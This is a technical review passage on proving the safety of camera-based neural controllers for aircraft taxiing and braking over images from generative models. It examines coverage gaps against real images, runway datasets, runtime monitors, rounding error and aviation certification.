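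Backward analysis decided 3,774 cells, including all 2,669 that Cai and colleagues proved. That total is almost exactly the number of cells that need no braking. Akinwande and colleagues do not make this comparison, and similar totals do not show that the cells are the same. If they are the same, the earlier proofs at 20 updates a second covered no state in which the camera mattered, and the main advance is in the 2,762 cells that the other analyses proved. Taxiing has no similar shortcut, because an aircraft that ignores its camera and rolls straight ahead eventually leaves the runway unless its heading is exactly parallel to the runway.

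Akinwande and colleagues say they have not found out why unrolling, which helped Cai and colleagues so much, decided only three cells here. One possibility is that their forward analysis does not round to grid cells after each step, so much of the error that unrolling removes never arises.

The 80% figure overstates how complete the colour result is. If the procedure has already decided every cell that braking distance alone can settle, only about 1,100 of the 8,175 decided cells depend on perception. It had not yet analysed 1,822 of the 1,825 undecided cells, and Akinwande and colleagues estimate that finishing would take about 3,600 GPU-hours in total. They describe the colour benchmark as previously unverified, which is true at 20 updates a second. At 10 updates a second, Cai and colleagues had already proved 5,707 cells safe in 3,609 hours, with a colour generator and a perception network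 that both used attention.

Akinwande and colleagues replaced that perception network with a convolutional one, because attention still takes a lot of computation to verify. The weights that an attention layer gives to the parts of an image always add up to 1, but bounding each weight separately discards this constraint. Suppose two weights each lie between 0.4 and 0.6 and both multiply a value of 1. The true sum is always 1, but the separate bounds allow anything from 0.8 to 1.2. Later layers widen this range further.

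To measure the cost, they gave three perception networks about 10 GPU-hours each on the colour benchmark.

| Perception network | Parameters | Cells proved safe | Average distance error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 98,000 | 120 | 0.38 m |
| Small attention network | 112,000 | 55 | 0.38 m |
| Original attention network | 1.73 million | 10 | 0.17 m |

The convolutional network allowed more than twice as many proofs as the attention network of similar size and accuracy. The original attention network estimated distance with less than half the error of the other two, but it was the hardest to verify, allowing only a twelfth as many proofs as the convolutional network.

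## Whether the generated images cover real operating conditions

All of these proofs concern generated images. Cai and colleagues state that safety with a generator does not guarantee safety in the real world. The value of a proof depends on how closely the generated images match what a real camera would record. The two can differ for three reasons. The generator may fail to reproduce its own training images. The training images may leave out conditions that the simulator can render, such as dusk or another part of the runway. And the simulator may render a scene differently from how a camera would record it.

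If every real image lies within a distance *a* of some simulator image at the same state, and every simulator image lies within *b* of some generated image, then every real image lies within *a* + *b* of some generated image. Three studies have measured distances related to *b* for taxiing, but only on images much like those in the training set. None of them measured *a* for an aircraft camera, and the best evidence about *a* comes from runway detection during landing.

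### Distance to the nearest generated image

Katz and colleagues compared their generator with its training images. For each training image x at state s, they computed

d(x) = min over z in the latent box of ‖x − g(s, z)‖₂.

For a training image x, let d(x) be the Euclidean distance from x to the closest image that the generator can produce at the same state. Changing a single pixel from black to white gives a distance of 1. The generator will almost never match a training image exactly, so its recall is defined relative to a chosen limit r, as the share of training images with d(x) ≤ r.

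A verifier can compute d(x) by branch and bound over the latent box. Unlike an ordinary search, this method also shows that no image from the box is much better than the best one it found.

The team had already compared simulator images with the closest generated ones by eye and seen that the small generator trained against the discriminator drew only views between the centreline dashes. They expected this mode collapse to worsen its recall, and its distances were indeed larger and more spread out than the distilled generator's. In its worst match, the generated image lacked large sections of a dash. The distilled generator's worst match, for a state near the limit of the training range, only had the runway's edge line at a slightly wrong angle.

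In the earlier invented image, the marking pixels are 0.4 brighter than the tarmac, so leaving out a four-pixel dash gives a distance of √(4 × 0.4²) = 0.8.

Generated images that no camera would record do not affect recall. This is reasonable for a proof, because extra images make it harder to complete but do not reduce what it covers. Real images that the generator cannot produce are more dangerous, because the proof may succeed without covering them.

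Narrowing the latent box removes generated images, so it cannot reduce d(x). Katz and colleagues cut the taxiing box from ±1 to ±0.8 to avoid artefacts and found no significant loss of recall, so most training images apparently still had a close match in the smaller box. Cai and colleagues report no recall check for the much narrower ±0.01 box of their braking generators.

Recall measures how much of the variety in the training images the generator covers, so it cannot detect conditions missing from those images. A generator trained without any images of rain can still have perfect recall.

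### Images kept out of training

In *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees*, Ma and colleagues write the full requirement as an assumption, on which their safety theorem depends:

sup over s and ω of ( inf over z of ‖h(s, ω) − g(s, z)‖ ) ≤ ε.

Here h(s, ω) is the image that the camera records at state s in surroundings ω, which include the lighting. The bracketed term is the distance from that image to the nearest generated image, as in the recall measure, and the outer term takes the largest such distance over all states and surroundings. The coverage gap is the smallest ε that satisfies the assumption.

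The team checked the assumption on a separate set of test images, using the gradient search over 2 to 64 latent variables described earlier. This is a stricter test than recall on training images, which a generator may have partly memorised. However, the team reports the error averaged over the test images, which cannot supply a value for ε because the assumption concerns the largest distance. The search should also keep z inside the latent box used for the proof, because the proof does not cover images from outside the box. The paper does not mention this restriction.

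One of the four tasks in that study uses real photographs. The team took 400 images in a miniature city with a camera on a one-tenth-scale car, labelled them by hand and fine-tuned a driving generator on them. The average error fell as the number of latent variables rose in this task too. The task therefore seems to compare generated images directly with those from a real camera, but only for a model car and at a resolution of 8×16 pixels.

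Akinwande and colleagues divided the 10,000 taxiing images from Katz and colleagues into training, tuning and test sets, and compared five generators on the 1,002 test images. The world models in the table are the generators they fitted directly to simulator images.

| Taxiing generator | Parameters | Pixel error | Structural similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original GAN, retrained | 2.76 million | 0.0414 | 0.855 |
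| Distilled GAN | 232,000 | 0.0407 | 0.849 |
| Small world model | 50,000 | 0.0368 | 0.867 |
| Medium world model | 136,000 | 0.0330 | 0.898 |
| Large world model | 231,000 | 0.0320 | 0.904 |

The large world model has almost the same number of parameters as the distilled GAN, so size does not explain its advantage. Multiplying a pixel error by √128 converts it to the distance scale of the recall measure, because each image has 128 pixels. Pixel errors of 0.0407 and 0.0320 therefore correspond to distances of about 0.46 and 0.36.

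But these errors don't measure coverage, because Akinwande and colleagues fixed the latent variables and did not search for the closest image. In the earlier example, a pixel at a given state shows a dash (0.85) in half the frames and bare tarmac (0.45) in the other half. The table compares three possible generators on that pixel.

| What the generator draws | Pixel error with z fixed | Average distance to nearest image | Largest distance to nearest image |
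|---|---|---|---|
| Dash or tarmac, depending on z | 0.28 | 0 | 0 |
| Always tarmac | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Always a faint dash, at 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

With z fixed, the collapsed generator that always produces tarmac scores as well as the one that can produce either tarmac or a dash. The faint dash scores best, although it appears in no simulator frame. A world model trained to reproduce the taxiing frames probably produces a similar faint dash, so its lower pixel error does not show that it covers more of the simulator's images than the GAN does.

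Fixing the latent variables matters less for the braking generators, because varying them within ±0.01 barely changes the image. Here the errors are much larger.

| Braking generator | Pixel error | Structural similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Grey images, GAN | 0.186 | 0.449 |
| Grey images, world model | 0.167 | 0.713 |
| Colour images, GAN | 0.191 | 0.489 |
| Colour images, world model | 0.118 | 0.823 |

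Akinwande and colleagues find that the GANs reproduce the average brightness of the scene but lose its structure. If that also holds for the conditions the GANs were built for, Cai and colleagues' braking proofs cover images quite unlike the simulator's. But the test may have put the GANs at a disadvantage. Akinwande and colleagues rendered the test frames themselves, and the GANs' training images are unpublished. A GAN trained with a different camera or different lighting would score badly on the new frames even if it reproduced its own training images well. The colour world model also received the sun's true altitude for each frame, which the GANs cannot take as input.

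### What averages and pixel distances leave out

The average error can stay low even when one image has a very poor match among the generated images. Suppose 999 out of 1,000 images lie at a distance of 0.3 from the nearest generated image and one lies at 1.5. In the invented runway image, a distance of 1.5 is enough to erase 14 of the 16 marking pixels. That one image raises the average pixel error over the whole set only from 0.0265 to 0.0268, which is far less than the differences between the taxiing generators above.

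Pixel distance also doesn't show where two images differ. A missing four-pixel dash gives a distance of 0.8, and so does a faint speckle that changes each of the 128 pixels by 0.07. A network that locates the centreline by its dashes might fail when the dash is missing but hardly react to the speckle. For another network, the speckle might be worse. With the weighted-sum network from the earlier haze example, removing four marking pixels shifts the estimate by 0.25 m, while the speckle can shift it by up to 1.4 m, depending on which pixels it brightens.

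Structural similarity is meant to capture patterns that pixel error misses, but it works less well on such small images. Akinwande and colleagues computed it over windows of 7×7 pixels, only 20 of which fit in an 8×16 image. A pixel near the centre falls in 14 windows and a corner pixel in only one, so errors near the corners have little effect on the score.

They also compared the perception network's estimates on simulator frames and generated ones, which is closer to what matters for steering. However, they plot only the median and the middle half of the estimates, leaving out the highest and lowest quarters, where the dangerous errors would be.

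A more direct test for a taxiing proof would compare held-out images with the steering range that the verifier has already computed for each cell of the state grid. If the network's steering angle for an image falls outside the range for that image's cell, the proof does not cover the image, even if its pixel distance to a generated image is small. An angle inside the range leaves the proof unaffected, however badly the generator reproduces the image. The taxiing studies do not report this test.

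Any such test can only sample the possible images. Suppose a miss is an image whose nearest generated match is further away than some chosen limit, and none of the 1,002 held-out frames is a miss. If the true miss rate were p, the chance of this result would be

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰².

This falls to 5% when p is about 0.3%, so at 95% confidence the miss rate could still be as high as 0.3%. The small taxiing system takes one image a second at 5 m/s, or 40 images over the 200 m the generator covers. At a miss rate of 0.3%, it would take a missed image about once in eight passes. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take about three million frames without a miss. Even then, the test would put a limit on how often misses occur, but not on how far the worst one is from the nearest generated image.

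The 0.3% limit also applies only to frames sampled in the same way. Katz and colleagues spread the aircraft's positions evenly over 22 m and its headings over 60°, but a taxiing aircraft under good control spends most of its time near the centreline. Only about 15 of the 1,002 frames would show the aircraft within 1 m of the centreline and 5° of the runway's direction. With no misses among 15 frames, the miss rate in those states could be as high as 18%.

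### From 200 metres of runway to an operational design domain

The held-out taxiing frames come from the same 200 m of runway as the training frames, so none of these measurements shows which conditions the simulator can produce but the training images lack. Those missing conditions may matter a great deal. For example, when Fremont and colleagues tested TaxiNet, it failed in the early morning and at a runway intersection.

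To judge whether a set of images is broad enough, a team needs an operational design domain, a written list of the conditions in which the system should work. *LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) defines one for runway detection during landing and provides a public collection of images to match it. The collection is a new version of the one Durand and colleagues used for their warped photographs.

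| | Taxiing images | LARD 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Runways | 1 | About 980, at 260 airports |
| Distance covered | 200 m along the runway | From 6,000 to 280 m before the runway threshold |
| Sideways offset | Up to 11 m | Up to 3°, which is 314 m at the far end and 15 m at the near end |
| Heading error | Up to 30° | Up to 24°, falling to 18.5° near the runway |
| Pitch and roll | Not part of the state | Pitch from −15° to 5°; roll up to 30°, falling to 10° near the runway |
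| Image sources | One flight simulator | Two flight simulators and three virtual globes |
| Images | 10,000 | About 110,000 |
| Weather and time of day | Variation left to future work | Optimal weather only; night left to future work |

LARD 2.0 is much broader than the taxiing set but much sparser. It has about 110 images per runway, spread over five sources and six dimensions of position and orientation. That may be enough to train a detector on many runways, but a generator for a particular runway would probably need far more, since the taxiing generator had 10,000 images for a state with only two dimensions.

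Bougacha and colleagues split the airports evenly between the training and test sets, so a detector cannot score well by memorising a runway. No one has run a comparable test on a taxiing generator. A generator that takes only the state as input could not produce images of a second runway with different markings, so a team would have to train a new generator for each runway or add the runway's features to the inputs.

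About a quarter of the planned LARD images are missing from the final set. Bougacha and colleagues discarded views from below ground level, runways with implausible bumps, and images with badly degraded or missing markings. Most of these problems were rendering faults, but paint also wears off real runways, so a cleaned training set may lack some difficult views that an aircraft could encounter.

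Real aircraft also stray outside the written limits. The collection labels a runway separately when the aircraft's pose exceeds the limits but stays within twice their range. A detector trained only on runways inside the limits found 4,632 of the 8,178 test runways in this outer band, while one trained on both groups found 7,808. Generators may also need training images from beyond the states a proof covers. Katz and colleagues included offsets of up to 11 m for a runway whose edges are 10 m from the centreline, and the distilled generator's worst match was still near the limit of its training range.

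Even this larger domain does not include variation in weather. Bougacha and colleagues kept the weather optimal because some of their sources cannot show night or bad weather. They plan to use the two flight simulators to vary cloud, lighting and season.

### How simulated runways differ from real ones

A detector's performance can also depend on the software that drew its training images. Bougacha and colleagues trained a separate detector on each of the five sources of LARD images and tested each detector on all five. The detector trained on X-Plane performed well on X-Plane images and poorly on the others, apparently because it had learned the simulator's runway models and textures. The detector trained on Google Earth Studio, which combines satellite photographs with three-dimensional scenery, transferred best to the other sources. A detector trained on all five sources had the highest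 average score.

The published taxiing generators learned from X-Plane alone, so they may reproduce the same peculiarities. The result is only indirect evidence of this, because it concerns detectors and because the other four sources are also synthetic.

The sources also differ in geometry. The same coordinates can mark points a few metres apart on two sources' versions of a runway, and Bougacha and colleagues had to calibrate each source separately. An error of that size would matter in a taxiing proof, where Boeing's requirement allows only 1.5 m. If the simulator draws the centreline 1 m away from the line used to measure the aircraft's position, every state label in the training set is wrong by 1 m.

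In *Synthetic Data for Robust Runway Detection*, Chigot, Wilson and colleagues (2025) tested detectors on real photographs. They had 1,000 daytime training images taken from an aircraft at 19 US airports, and they rendered 10,000 images of 199 airports in X-Plane 12. They tested the detectors on 200 daytime and 200 night photographs from eight other airports. The table gives average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that is higher when a detector draws its box closely around the runway.

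| Training images | Real day | Real night |
|---|---|---|
| Real, day only | 58.60 | 15.21 |
| Synthetic, day only | 59.04 | Not reported |
| Synthetic, half day and half night | 57.55 | 43.22 |
| Real day images mixed with synthetic day images | 65.25 | Not reported |
| Real day images mixed with synthetic day and night images | 66.77 | 43.38 |
| The same mixture, with feature alignment | 67.50 | 43.75 |

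Feature alignment adds a loss term that makes the detector's internal representations of real and synthetic runways similar. It improved on plain mixing by less than one point.

The similar daytime scores for real and synthetic training do not mean that the images are alike. The synthetic set was ten times larger and covered ten times as many airports. The detector had also been pretrained on a large collection of ordinary photographs, which Chigot and colleagues suggest helped it handle real runway images. This pretraining may also partly explain why their X-Plane detector did better than the LARD results would suggest. The two studies used different detectors and test images, so their scores are not comparable.

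Mixing real and synthetic images gives clearer evidence that the two differ. Adding 1,000 real images to the 10,000 synthetic daytime ones raised the score from 59.04 to 65.25. The synthetic set already included the same airports, so the real images added no new runways. They probably added details of appearance that the simulator lacked.

At night, synthetic images helped far more. The detector trained only on real daytime images scored 15.21, while the one trained on synthetic day and night images scored 43.22, even though its training data included no real night images of runways. This suggests that, for a proof, simulating a missing condition is much better than leaving it out. But the same detector scored 14 points lower at night than by day. Chigot and colleagues had no real night images to train on, so their results don't show how much of that gap comes from the simulator's errors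 in rendering night and how much from the greater difficulty of finding a runway in the dark.

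## What a proof over generated images guarantees

No camera appears in the taxiing proofs. They concern a generator g, a controller π (the perception network and steering law together) and an aircraft model F. Written out, the result is:

for every starting state s₀ in the proved region and every sequence z₀, z₁, z₂, … from the latent box, the states sₜ₊₁ = F(sₜ, π(g(sₜ, zₜ))) all stay on the runway.

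This statement applies to a real aircraft only if four further conditions hold. The aircraft must start in the proved region. It must move as F predicts, which means at constant speed, without wind or slipping tyres. The onboard computer must calculate the same π that the verifier analysed. And each camera image must be one that g can produce for the aircraft's true state, or differ from such an image by no more than the analysis allows for.

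The first three conditions apply to any proof about a controller, and only the fourth comes from replacing the camera. An analysis can allow for errors in the motion model by adding a bounded disturbance at every step. Akinwande and colleagues include such a disturbance in their general formulation but set it to zero for both taxiing and braking.

### From generated images to real ones

In *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees*, Ma and colleagues assume that every real image lies within a distance ε of some generated image for the same state. They then compare two growing sets of states:

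real: Sₜ₊₁ = { F(s, π(o)) : s in Sₜ, o = h(s, ω) }

verified: Ŝₜ₊₁ = { F(s, π(o)) : s in Ŝₜ, ‖o − g(s, z)‖ ≤ ε for some z in the latent box }

The theorem is that the verified set Ŝₜ always contains the real set Sₜ, and the proof is by induction. Both sets start from the same state. Suppose Ŝₜ contains Sₜ after t steps, and let o be any image that the real aircraft could record at a state s in Sₜ. By the assumption, some generated image for s lies within ε of o, so the definition of Ŝₜ₊₁ allows o at s. The real aircraft's next state is therefore in Ŝₜ₊₁. The same argument applies at every step, so the aircraft stays on the runway for the whole run if the verified set does.

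The argument works only if the verifier bounds the controller's output on every image within ε of a generated one, not just on the generated images. The assumption also covers all surroundings ω. If these include a parked vehicle or a dirty lens, either ε must be large enough to cover the resulting images or the operational design domain must exclude these conditions.

Ma and colleagues do not appear to have included this margin, ε, in their experiments. They explain that α,β-CROWN bounds the controller's output at each step, but they give no value for ε and do not mention enlarging the set of images. In the 2025 version, even the proof omits ε at a crucial line and treats the real image as one of the generated ones, an error the 2026 version corrects. Their test of the assumption could not supply a value for ε because it measured only average errors. If the verifier covered only generated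 images, their published probabilities apply to the generator and would carry over to a camera only if ε were zero.

The safety threshold for the taxiing task appears to be 12.5 m from the centreline, but the generator's training images stop at 10 m. For an aircraft between those distances, the proof relies on images generated for positions outside the training data.

### How much the margin costs

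On held-out frames, Akinwande and colleagues' best taxiing generator had a pixel error of 0.032, equivalent to an image distance of about 0.36. Suppose, for illustration, that the perception network's estimate of cross-track position can change by up to 5 m per unit of image distance. If a real image is 0.36 away from the nearest generated image, the network's estimates for the two could then differ by 1.8 m. That is more than the 1.5 m deviation allowed under Boeing's requirement, on a runway that extends 10 m to each side of the centerline.

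In the earlier example of a cell about 2.1 m from the centreline, the generated images gave steering angles between −2.4° and −1.0°, all towards the centre. An extra 1.8 m of error widens this range by 0.74 × 1.8, or about 1.3°, at each end. The range becomes −3.7° to 0.3°, so the analysis can no longer show that the aircraft turns towards the centreline.

The figure of 5 m per unit is not especially pessimistic. In the invented 128-pixel image, moving all 16 marking pixels changes the image by 0.4 × √32, or about 2.3. If the views from the two runway edges differed by that much, an accurate network would have to change its estimate by 20 m between them, an average of almost 9 m per unit. Training can remove unnecessary sensitivity, but a network that locates the aircraft from a few painted lines has to respond strongly when those lines move.

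Julian and colleagues steered the small taxiing network off the runway with disturbances of at most 0.028 per pixel, which amount to a distance of at most 0.32. A neighbourhood of radius 0.36 contains all such disturbances, so a proof for this network with ε = 0.36 would probably fail, although the study used simulator images rather than generated ones. The value of ε also has to cover the worst image, not the average one, so the missing dash in the earlier example, at a distance of 0.8, would add 4 m at 5 m per unit.

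The margin also brings back the pixel ball that the generator was supposed to replace, now around every generated image.

The assumption could instead limit the difference in steering, measured in degrees. For every real image, some generated image of the same state would have to make the controller steer within η of the same angle. The induction works as before, and the verifier only has to widen each cell's steering range by η. Pixel differences that do not affect the steering then require no extra widening. However, a team would have to check the assumption again whenever it retrained the controller, and η would still have to cover the real image whose steering angle is matched least closely.

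Geng and colleagues trained their generator to reproduce the controller's actions as well as the image. The University of Florida announcement *New preprint* reports that the group transferred guarantees from the generator to the real image-based system. They tested this on a simulated car and simple control games, so "real" here means the original simulator, not a physical camera.

### What 2,000 starting states can establish

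Katz and colleagues covered every starting state in their proved region by dividing it into cells. Ma and colleagues instead draw N starting states at random and verify each one separately, for all latent values and a fixed number of steps. If V of the N starts pass, then with confidence 1 − δ

P(safe) ≥ V/N − √( ln(2/δ) / 2N ).

The study used 2,000 starts and a δ of 0.05. If all 2,000 pass, the bound is 1 − √(3.69/4,000), or about 97%. This is a probability over starting states, so it applies only if the aircraft's actual starts follow the same distribution as the sampled ones. The coverage assumption must also hold.

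The formula works for any share of passes, so its bound is loose when every start passes. In that case, the calculation used earlier for the held-out frames gives a tighter bound. With 2,000 passes and no failures, it limits the share of starts that would not pass to 0.15%, so the guarantee is that at least 99.85% would pass.

The sampled bound is far weaker than the safety target for large transport aircraft. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues, 2026) gives that target as at most 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per flight hour, whereas the sampled bound applies to one run of a fixed length. If each flight lasts two hours and includes one such run, the target permits two failed runs per billion, even if taxiing could use up the whole allowance. The sampled bound allows up to 30 million failed runs per billion,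 or 1.5 million with the better calculation. Reaching one in a billion by sampling would take about three billion verified starts.

Sampled starts cannot replace a proof over the whole region when the permitted failure rate is this low. The sample cannot rule out a 3% failure rate, but the true rate may be lower, and a start that fails verification may still be safe. Leaving the runway at 5 m/s may also be classed as less than catastrophic, which would make the target less demanding.

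### Latent variables that change during a run

The closed-loop proofs cover runs in which the latent variables change at any step, as well as runs in which they stay constant. A proof for constant values alone would not cover a cloud shadow that crosses the runway halfway through a run. It would also not suit the taxiing generator, whose latent variables represent the position of the centreline dashes, which changes as the aircraft rolls. The theorem of Ma and colleagues covers both constant and changing values, because their reachable set allows the surroundings to change at each step, even though their model draws them only once per run.

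Some of these changes never happen, such as a sun that jumps across the sky, and their effect depends on the controller. Suppose lighting can bias the cross-track estimate by up to 1 m in either direction. With the taxiing controller, a constant bias of 1 m leaves the aircraft 1 m off the centreline. In a linearised version of the aircraft model, a bias that changes sign at the worst moments pushes it less than 1% further, because the steering law barely overshoots. With a controller that makes the aircraft swing from side to side, well-timed changes in the bias could make each swing larger than the last.

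A team can rule out most jumps in sunlight by dividing the range of sun altitudes into slices and running a separate proof for each. The sun's altitude changes by at most 0.17° in the 40 seconds the aircraft needs to taxi 200 m, so if neighbouring slices overlap by 0.2°, every real run falls entirely within one slice. Dividing the 90° range of Akinwande and colleagues into eighteen slices of about 5° would require more proofs, but each would cover much less variation in the images.

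### Failures that no camera would record

When a proof fails, the verifier may return a state and latent values that make the aircraft leave the runway. The image generated from these values could be an artefact, like those Katz and colleagues found near the ends of their latent ranges. In *Efficient Verification of Neural Networks Against LVM Based Specifications*, Hanspal (2023) names scalability and the effect of reconstruction quality on verification outcomes as the two main concerns about proofs over latent spaces. As a remedy, Hanspal proposes an invertible encoder, which makes the outcome independent of how well a decoder reconstructs images. The study covers pose and attribute changes in general vision tasks.

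A latent variable with a physical unit makes a failure much easier to investigate. If the failure occurs with the sun 12° above the horizon, an engineer can set the simulator to that sun angle and the same aircraft state, then run the perception network on the resulting image. GAN noise has no corresponding simulator setting, so the engineer can only look for a similar image among those already collected.

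Akinwande and colleagues recheck each unsafe run in more precise arithmetic, which rules out rounding as the cause, but the failure could still be an artefact of the image generator. They cite research showing that failures found with generators of this kind carry over to real systems, but it studied a two-armed robot, so it is weak evidence about runways. Artefacts hardly affect the totals in their braking benchmark, because about 3,300 of the 3,464 unsafe cells contain states from which even full braking would not stop the car in time. Fewer than 200 of the failures can therefore depend on the images.

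### Rounding error

A verifier's proof assumes exact arithmetic, but its software rounds numbers. A bound that should be −0.000001 might therefore come out as +0.000001, causing the verifier to report a proof when it should report a failure. Akinwande and colleagues computed their bounds in 32-bit arithmetic and performed the final comparisons in 64-bit. They do not claim that their results hold despite rounding errors in the software that computes the bounds.

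Rounding errors are probably small. A 32-bit number near 60 m is accurate to about two millionths of a metre, and even thousands of such errors would usually add up to far less than the width of a grid cell. The team also switched off TF32, a faster format on graphics processors that keeps only about three significant digits. A single rounding in TF32 could change 60 m by 3 cm. Requiring every proof to pass by a clear margin, such as a centimetre, would remove most of the remaining doubt. The aircraft's computer also rounds, possibly in a different order or with fewer digits, so the margin should cover both computers' errors.

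### Proofs that pass because hard images are missing

Rounding errors might undermine a proof that passes by a narrow margin, but even a wide margin can result from a poor generator. Suppose a perception network makes an error of 3 m whenever the centreline dash is out of view. A generator that always draws the dash will never produce the images that cause this error, and a verifier might prove that the error stays below 1 m. The proof is correct for that generator, and it is easier to complete than one for a better generator because the verifier has to bound the error over fewer images.

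A team that wants a successful proof has an incentive to use a narrow generator, even if nobody intends to cheat. After a failed attempt, narrowing the latent box is the simplest thing to try. The verifier returns the same result whether this discards artefacts, as in the taxiing proofs, or images of dusk.

Training a controller to pass the proof strengthens the effect. Ma and colleagues add a safety loss,

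( |upper bound| + |lower bound| ) / (K − 1),

where the bounds enclose the aircraft's distance from the centreline over K steps of generated images. They keep a pool of the starting states with the worst values and train on these more often. This produced controllers with much higher verified probabilities than the three earlier training methods they compared. But it rewards steady behaviour only on images that the generator can draw. On other images, the controller's behaviour depends on the rest of its training, and the rise in verified probability gives no information about it.

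### What a proof adds to testing

The main argument for the method is that a proof covers every state and latent value in a range, while tests only sample them. The size of this advantage depends on the number of inputs. When Julian and colleagues treated 128 pixels as independent inputs, a verifier found failures that sampling missed. A generator reduces the inputs to a few, which makes verification feasible but also makes sampling more effective.

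In the grey-image braking benchmark, the proof confirmed that every cell in which Akinwande and colleagues had found no failure by sampling was safe. Nobody could have known this without the proof, and Cai and colleagues' earlier simulations had missed one unsafe cell. The benchmark favours sampling because its latent box is so narrow that the images hardly vary. Finding failures by sampling would be harder if the sun, visibility and cloud all varied widely at every step.

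A failed proof can also show where the generator needs more data. If the counterexample is an artefact, the team can render more simulator frames near that state, retrain the generator and attempt the proof again. If it is realistic, the perception network needs more training. This process corrects a generator that produces too many unrealistic images, but not one that leaves out difficult images, because then the proof succeeds and there is no counterexample.

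### Checking the assumption on board

The aircraft could also test the coverage assumption while it taxis. For each live image x, software would search the latent box for a z that satisfies

‖x − g(s, z)‖ ≤ ε.

A simple gradient search is enough, because an image passes if the search finds any z that satisfies the inequality, and missing one only causes a false alarm. As long as every image passes, each step of the induction holds, so the aircraft is guaranteed to stay in the verified set until the first alarm. It is still on the runway at that point, and a backup such as braking to a stop can take over. The backup has to be safe from every state in the verified set, and frequent alarms would make the system useless in the weather where they occur.

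The difficulty is that s must be the aircraft's true state, which the camera is there to estimate. Suppose the aircraft is 3 m left of the centreline, but worn paint and a bright seam in the tarmac make the image look like a view from the centre. The image is close to those generated for the centreline, so a search over all states would accept it, and the network would steer as if the aircraft were centred.

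A sound check therefore needs an independent measurement of position and heading, such as from satellite navigation. If the position is accurate only to half a metre, the image must pass for every state within that half metre, which requires a larger ε. An aircraft with a second source this good depends less on its camera, though having both still protects it if one fails.

*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision based Autonomy* (2025) makes the related argument that fixed assumptions, such as bounded errors, limit when existing guarantees hold. It proposes adjusting the guarantee to the conditions met in operation and tests the idea on a simple control game in which a car must climb a hill.

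Researchers have built monitors for landing systems that instead check whether a network's estimates are consistent with each other. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) adapts a method that satellite navigation receivers use to detect a faulty signal. Its network estimates the image positions of the four runway corners and the uncertainty of each. Software then finds the aircraft pose that best fits these estimates and measures how far they are from the corner positions that pose would produce. Four corners give eight coordinates and a pose has six unknowns, which leaves two degrees of freedom for detecting inconsistent estimates.

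Valentin and colleagues tested the monitor by shifting the predicted far end of the runway by 184 m, imitating a mistake the network had made. The shifted cases separated clearly from the normal ones. The networks ran at 30 to 60 images a second on a laptop. The monitor still accepts a wrong prediction if the errors in all four corners match another possible pose, because the fit is then perfect. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that the method gets weaker as the corner errors become more correlated. Fog or low sun could plausibly cause correlated errors because it affects the whole image at once.

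Valentin and colleagues (2026) monitor the inside of the network by describing each part of an image as a combination of at most 8 of 512 learned patterns. They call a pattern contentful if it appears about equally often in runway images from four sources, and stylistic if it is concentrated in some of them. A simple classifier then uses the patterns in a new image to estimate whether the network has found enough of a runway for its answer to be trusted. With 34 patterns, the classifier ranked a random image with a runway above a random image without one in 96% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing.

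The images without a runway were crops of the same pictures with all four runway corners outside the frame. Distinguishing these from images with a runway is much easier than distinguishing a reliable view of a runway in fog from an unreliable one. The images came from LARD 2.0, which contains only optimal weather. Reliance on contentful patterns was also a poor guide to accuracy. Two versions of the network relied on them about equally (82% and 80%), but their median errors on test images were 1.9 and 3.2 pixels.

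In *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control*, Farid, Snyder and colleagues train a failure predictor for robots in general, with guaranteed limits on both missed failures and false alarms. With such limits, a safety calculation could include the monitor's own errors. Neither landing monitor has these limits, and neither measures how far a live image is from a generated set.

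### What regulators would require

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed guidance for machine learning systems that assist humans or work alongside them. The guidance centres on learning assurance, the evidence that a trained system will behave as intended. According to Valentin and colleagues, it also calls for monitoring the network's input, output and internal representation of the situation during operation. They consider how to technically produce learning assurance evidence for neural networks an open problem.

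For a proof over generated images, monitoring the input would mean checking that current conditions fall within the latent box the proof covers. That is practical if the box's dimensions are measurable quantities such as visibility and sun altitude, but not if they are GAN noise. The two landing monitors check the output and the internal representation instead.

Valentin and colleagues also cite DO-178C, the standard for software in commercial aircraft, which treats testing as only one part of verification because testing cannot show that there are no errors. This favours a method that can prove properties of the trained network. But so far the only evidence for the coverage assumption comes from tests on samples, which have the same limitation.
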